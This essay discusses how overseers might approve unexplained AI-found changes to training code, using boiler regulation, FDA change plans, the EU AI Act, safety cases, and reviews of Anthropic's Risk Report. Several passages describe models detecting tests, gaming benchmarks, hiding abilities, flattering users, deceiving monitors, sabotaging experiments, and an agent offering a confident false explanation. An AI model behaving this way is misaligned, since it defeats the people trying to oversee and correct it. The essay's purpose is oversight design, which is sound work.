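The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions on American steamboats between 1816 and 1848, and more than 2,500 deaths from them. Some engineers thought the pressure had simply risen until the boiler walls gave way. Others thought that when the water ran low, the overheated iron broke down the steam and released hydrogen, which exploded. The inventor Jacob Perkins blamed water that splashed into overheated steam and suddenly vaporised.

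In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, set up a committee to investigate, and the US Treasury paid for its apparatus. The committee found no evidence for the hydrogen theory. When it sprayed water into very hot, dry steam, the pressure fell instead of jumping. It also burst boilers on purpose and found that a gradual rise in pressure was enough to cause a violent explosion.

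These experiments didn't explain every accident, but they gave inspectors a good idea of what to test. Congress made little use of them at first. A law of 1838 required regular inspections without specifying how an inspector should test a boiler, and the explosions continued. A much stricter law in 1852 limited the pressure in a standard boiler to 110 pounds per square inch and required inspectors to test the boiler with cold water at 165, one and a half times as much. (Water barely compresses, so a boiler that fails this test splits or leaks instead of exploding.) The law also required engineers and pilots to have licences, which inspectors could take away.

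Historians' counts suggest that deaths from steamboat explosions fell by well over half in the years after the law took effect. Boats, crews and traffic were changing too, so the law may not explain the whole drop. The law also left gaps. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana, one of which had recently been hastily patched, exploded and killed more than 1,100 people. The law didn't cover factory boilers, and Massachusetts wrote detailed rules for them only after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905.

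Congress regulated boilers without waiting for a complete theory. It required a test with a margin of safety, repeated inspections, and a way to stop people who broke the rules. But boilers are a favourable case, because most of the danger came from pressure, which an inspector could raise on purpose, and a language model has no single equivalent quantity to test.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

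The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including programs like the lesion team's. A company normally needs a new review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for machine learning teams, which may want to retrain their networks every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later.

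In a plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan. Otherwise it will usually need a new review.

Suppose the lesion team's plan allows it to retrain the network with any learning rate in a certain range. The new version must miss no more melanomas than the old one on 2,000 sealed photographs, both overall and for each of four skin types and three kinds of camera. Combination 37 could pass without anyone explaining it. The team would have to go back to the FDA before letting patients use the program at home, because that is a different use.

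The plan requires the team to choose its tests before it has a winning combination to defend, so the team can't easily drop a test just because combination 37 did badly on it. The plan should also specify when to replace the sealed photographs, since they become less useful with reuse.

This arrangement works well for blind search within known limits, such as a range of learning rates, but much less well for an AI agent that can rewrite any part of the training code. Such an agent may come up with a change that nobody described beforehand, and a plan broad enough to cover everything it might do would hardly restrict it.

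### A duty to write down reasons

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation that explains their design decisions. Under Annex XI, it must include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and what the model is "designed to optimise for". Developers must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. They don't need anyone to approve their reasons before they release a model.

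The Act doesn't define "rationale". A workable reading is the developer's reason for making the choice, which may be nothing more than a test result. "We tried 200 settings, this one had the lowest error, and it kept most of its lead in seven fresh training runs" is a good reason for a decision. An official might likewise accept Shazeer's table of results, though not his appeal to "divine benevolence". Read strictly, the word might instead mean an account of why the choice works, but then no developer could honestly supply one for an unexplained improvement.

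Admitting that the mechanism is unknown, and reporting the number of settings tried and the results of fresh runs, is also more useful to an overseer than offering a speculative mechanism. The number of settings lets her estimate how much of the gain was luck, and the fresh runs let her check. A developer who feels obliged to supply a mechanism can easily get a convincing one from an AI agent, and the official reading it may not be able to tell whether it is true. The AI Office could reduce the temptation to do this by stating that it accepts "unknown" as an answer when the developer includes a record of the search and its tests.

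Annex XI also requires the assumptions to be stated, and these may matter more than the rationale when nobody can explain a change. The lesion team could state its assumption that future photographs will come from hospital cameras. A reader who knows nothing about neural networks can see when that stops being true.

The word "key" leaves another gap, because a change that saves 3% of a training run may not count as a key design choice, and a search could produce dozens of such changes. A developer could carefully document its model's structure and still leave out most of what the search changed.

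### Judging by results

An overseer could ignore explanations and approve any change that passes good enough tests. This is reasonable given how little evidence there is that unexplained changes generally fail more often than explained ones. It also spares her from judging explanations that sound better than they are, such as the rationale for the heart drugs in the CAST trial.

Nobody can count a harm they haven't thought to measure, as OpenAI learned when an update made GPT-4o flatter users. Language models are also harder to test than drugs, because a model can detect a test and behave better during it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks on which companies report results.

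Approval by results is easiest to defend when harm would show up quickly and the developer could reverse it. A change to a data centre's scheduling formula fits this description well, and much better than a change to a model that can tell when someone is testing it.

### Requiring understanding

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed a different standard in a 2023 essay, *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. He worried mainly about deception, because further tests of behaviour may not expose a model that behaves well because it is trying to pass. Under his proposal, evaluators would also test how well developers understand their own models, without prescribing a method. For example, an evaluator could plant a hidden flaw in a copy of a model and see whether the developer's techniques find it, or ask the developer to predict how the model will behave in a new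 situation.

A plausible story is much less likely to pass such a test than to satisfy a requirement for a written explanation. The test also puts the burden on the developer, who has the weights, the training records and the money.

The best objection to the test is that nobody could currently pass a demanding version of it for a large language model, so a strict rule would amount to a ban. A lenient rule might let through developers who understand only the flaws that evaluators know how to plant. Supporters can reply that a ban is right if the model could do irreparable harm. That is a serious argument for the most dangerous systems, but a poor reason to delay every small improvement. Developers would have had to wait six years for even a partial explanation of gated layers before using them, and there is no sign that the delay would have made anyone safer.

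Understanding a model is also different from understanding a change. A developer might know a model well enough to find most of its hidden faults without knowing why a change made its training code run 3% faster. For an overseer concerned about harm, understanding the model is more useful.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for a particular use and environment. Britain required one for every offshore oil installation after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator breaks the main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and states its assumptions, so that critics can challenge a specific part of the argument.

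A safety case suits unexplained changes because it doesn't have to rest on an explanation. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues (2024), describes several kinds of argument for AI. A developer can argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it is trustworthy enough to behave well even though it could do harm. Only the last depends heavily on what the model is like inside.

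The strongest objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want a particular answer. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A 2009 review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had treated it as paperwork to complete rather than a search for hazards. They missed the danger that caused the fire, largely because they had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

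Cotra has a related doubt about auditing AI companies. They don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own argument, but that is of little use if nobody knows what a good argument would contain.

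### An argument that rests on weakness

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the fullest attempts at such an argument. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, makes eight main claims. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. One supporting claim relies on experience with Anthropic's earlier models, the sort of reasoning that failed for the Nimrod. Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and lists ways in which the argument might be wrong, for instance if models notice tests more often than the company believes.

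METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this section in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

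An overseer who approves a model on these grounds is relying on the model's weakness. That can be a good reason, but it becomes less sound with each improvement. Twenty unexplained changes that each make training 3% more efficient would let a company do 1.8 times as much training on the same chips (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.8). Each change might look harmless compared with the last, but together they could produce a model that the original argument no longer covers. The overseer should therefore set a level of capability at which the approval expires, even if the model has behaved well until then.

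Measuring that level is getting harder. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged, partly from past trends, that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models now score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported the wider trend in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

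METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research show how quickly such an argument can weaken. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. By August, Anthropic rated the risk as low rather than very low. METR agreed with that rating in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

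Outside reviewers also depend on what the company lets them see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research was redacted, so readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as METR's reviewers have to trust some of Anthropic's judgements.

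### Enough people to check

Each of these standards depends on somebody having time to apply it. Suppose an AI company's agents propose 300 changes to its training code each week, and six reviewers can each check ten a week properly. The reviewers can then cover one change in five. If the agents double their output, coverage falls to one in ten, even though nobody has decided to lower the standard.

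*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. AI could narrow the gap in some ways. Agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept for themselves. People who no longer write routine code could spend the time reviewing it. But companies may instead employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to spot mistakes.

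The paper proposes 14 measures for tracking the spread of automation and its effects. A company could record how much time its researchers spend on review, which actions its agents may take without permission, and how much AI contributes to decisions such as launching a training run. It could also instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a sealed copy of its research environment, and count how often its reviewers and monitors notice. This would test whether oversight catches sabotage, but it wouldn't show whether a model would attempt it unprompted.

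Another measure is the share of AI-written work that turns out to be faulty, broken down by how much review it received. This comes closest to measuring the gap directly, but companies could easily misread it. Reviewers spend longest on the changes that worry them, so heavily reviewed code may contain more faults than code nobody looked at. To learn whether review helps, a company would have to choose at random which of its ordinary changes get extra attention. It would also have to keep looking for faults for months afterwards, because some can go unnoticed that long. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in August that one set of its misuse filters had contained a gap that the company had not noticed for eleven months.

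If people can't review changes faster, companies can slow the work that needs review. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access. It also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

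Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a wait addresses a problem particular to AI research, which is that a faulty model can help build its successor before anyone has found the fault.

The two measures differ in how much they delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. If applied to every new model, a 14-day wait would put off fully automated AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months. These estimates come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they don't account for what reviewers find in the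 extra time. Six weeks spent on better tests could be quite valuable even if it barely changes when powerful AI arrives.

Both measures are voluntary, so companies can drop them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had abandoned an earlier commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered that the company needed the flexibility. He may be right, but an overseer deciding whether to approve a change should hesitate to rely on a safeguard that the developer can remove when it becomes inconvenient.

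### A decision on a 3% gain

Imagine a company that runs a public chatbot and is about to spend $100 million training the next version. One of its AI agents has tried 200 changes to the training code. The best one alters the order in which the model sees its examples, and seems to save 5% of the computing. The agent wrote a confident explanation, but the gain remained when engineers removed the supposed cause, so the company doesn't know why the change works.

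The agent and the team running it should hand over the code and a record of all 200 attempts, and have no further say in whether the change is approved. A second team, whose pay doesn't depend on efficiency, should train small models from scratch with the old code and the new. An outside evaluator should keep a set of sealed tests and be able to refuse the change.

The second team first checks whether the gain is real. If the computing needed varies by about 2% from one run to the next, it takes

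n = 2 × 7.85 × (2/3)² ≈ 7

runs with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 3%. Say the fresh runs show an average saving of 3%, not 5%. On this budget the change is worth about $3 million, and this is the benefit that the overseer should weigh against the risk.

The company should next run every behavioural test it would run on a new model, because it doesn't understand the change well enough to justify skipping any. These include tests for flattery, deception and exceeding permissions, and tests in languages and subjects unrelated to efficiency. The outside evaluator adds the sealed tests. The team compares the old and new versions at three sizes, because a difference that is tiny in the smallest model but grows with size is a warning about the full model.

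If the new version is no worse, the company uses the change in the full training run and releases the model in stages, keeping the previous model ready to take over. Suppose the chatbot handles ten million conversations a day, and users and automatic checks normally report a serious fault in ten of every million. The overseer and the company agree on the following limits before the release begins:

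| Who uses the new model | For how long | Serious reports expected | Withdraw at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Two weeks | Almost none | 1 |
| 1% of users | One week | 7 | 12 |
| 10% of users | One week | 70 | 90 |
| Everyone | Each week from then on | 700 | 780 |

If the new model is as good as the old one, and reports arrive independently, the limit of 12 has about a 5% chance of causing a needless withdrawal. If the new model is twice as bad, the limit has about a 75% chance of catching it. The next stage would almost certainly catch it if the limit did not.

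Counts only work for faults that people report, so the overseer needs two other triggers. A single clear case of the model deceiving its monitors is enough to withdraw it. If several testers say that something feels wrong, the release stops at its current stage until someone has investigated, even if all the numbers are good. The company doesn't have to find the cause before withdrawing the model, since it approved the change without an explanation.

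The approval covers this chatbot, at this size, trained on this kind of data. If the company later wants to use the change in a model ten times larger, it must apply again. Until a waiting period is over, the new model should not write training data or code for its successor, because withdrawing the new model would not undo its effects on the successor.

The overseer should probably approve the change on these terms. Suppose the tests cost $500,000, and there is a 5% chance that the company will have to withdraw the model, at a cost of $20 million. The expected loss from withdrawal is $1 million, so the change is still worth about $1.5 million after both costs. It is worth making as long as the chance of withdrawal is below 12.5%.

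The answer changes if the company can't undo a failure. Suppose it plans to publish the model's weights, so that anyone can download and keep them, and a hidden fault could do $10 billion of damage. Then the change is worth making only if the chance that it introduces such a fault is below one in 4,000. Millions of conversations without a fault wouldn't show that the risk is this low, because the fault might appear only in conditions no one has tried. A track record would help little, because by Littlewood and Strigini's formula the company would need about 4,000 similar changes, all free of trouble.

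The overseer should refuse, because the company would be risking an enormous loss to save $3 million. She might reconsider if someone found an explanation that correctly predicted new results, or if the change brought a much larger benefit, such as a treatment for a fatal disease. In the meantime, the company can use the new code for the chatbot it runs on its own computers, and publish only models trained with the old code.
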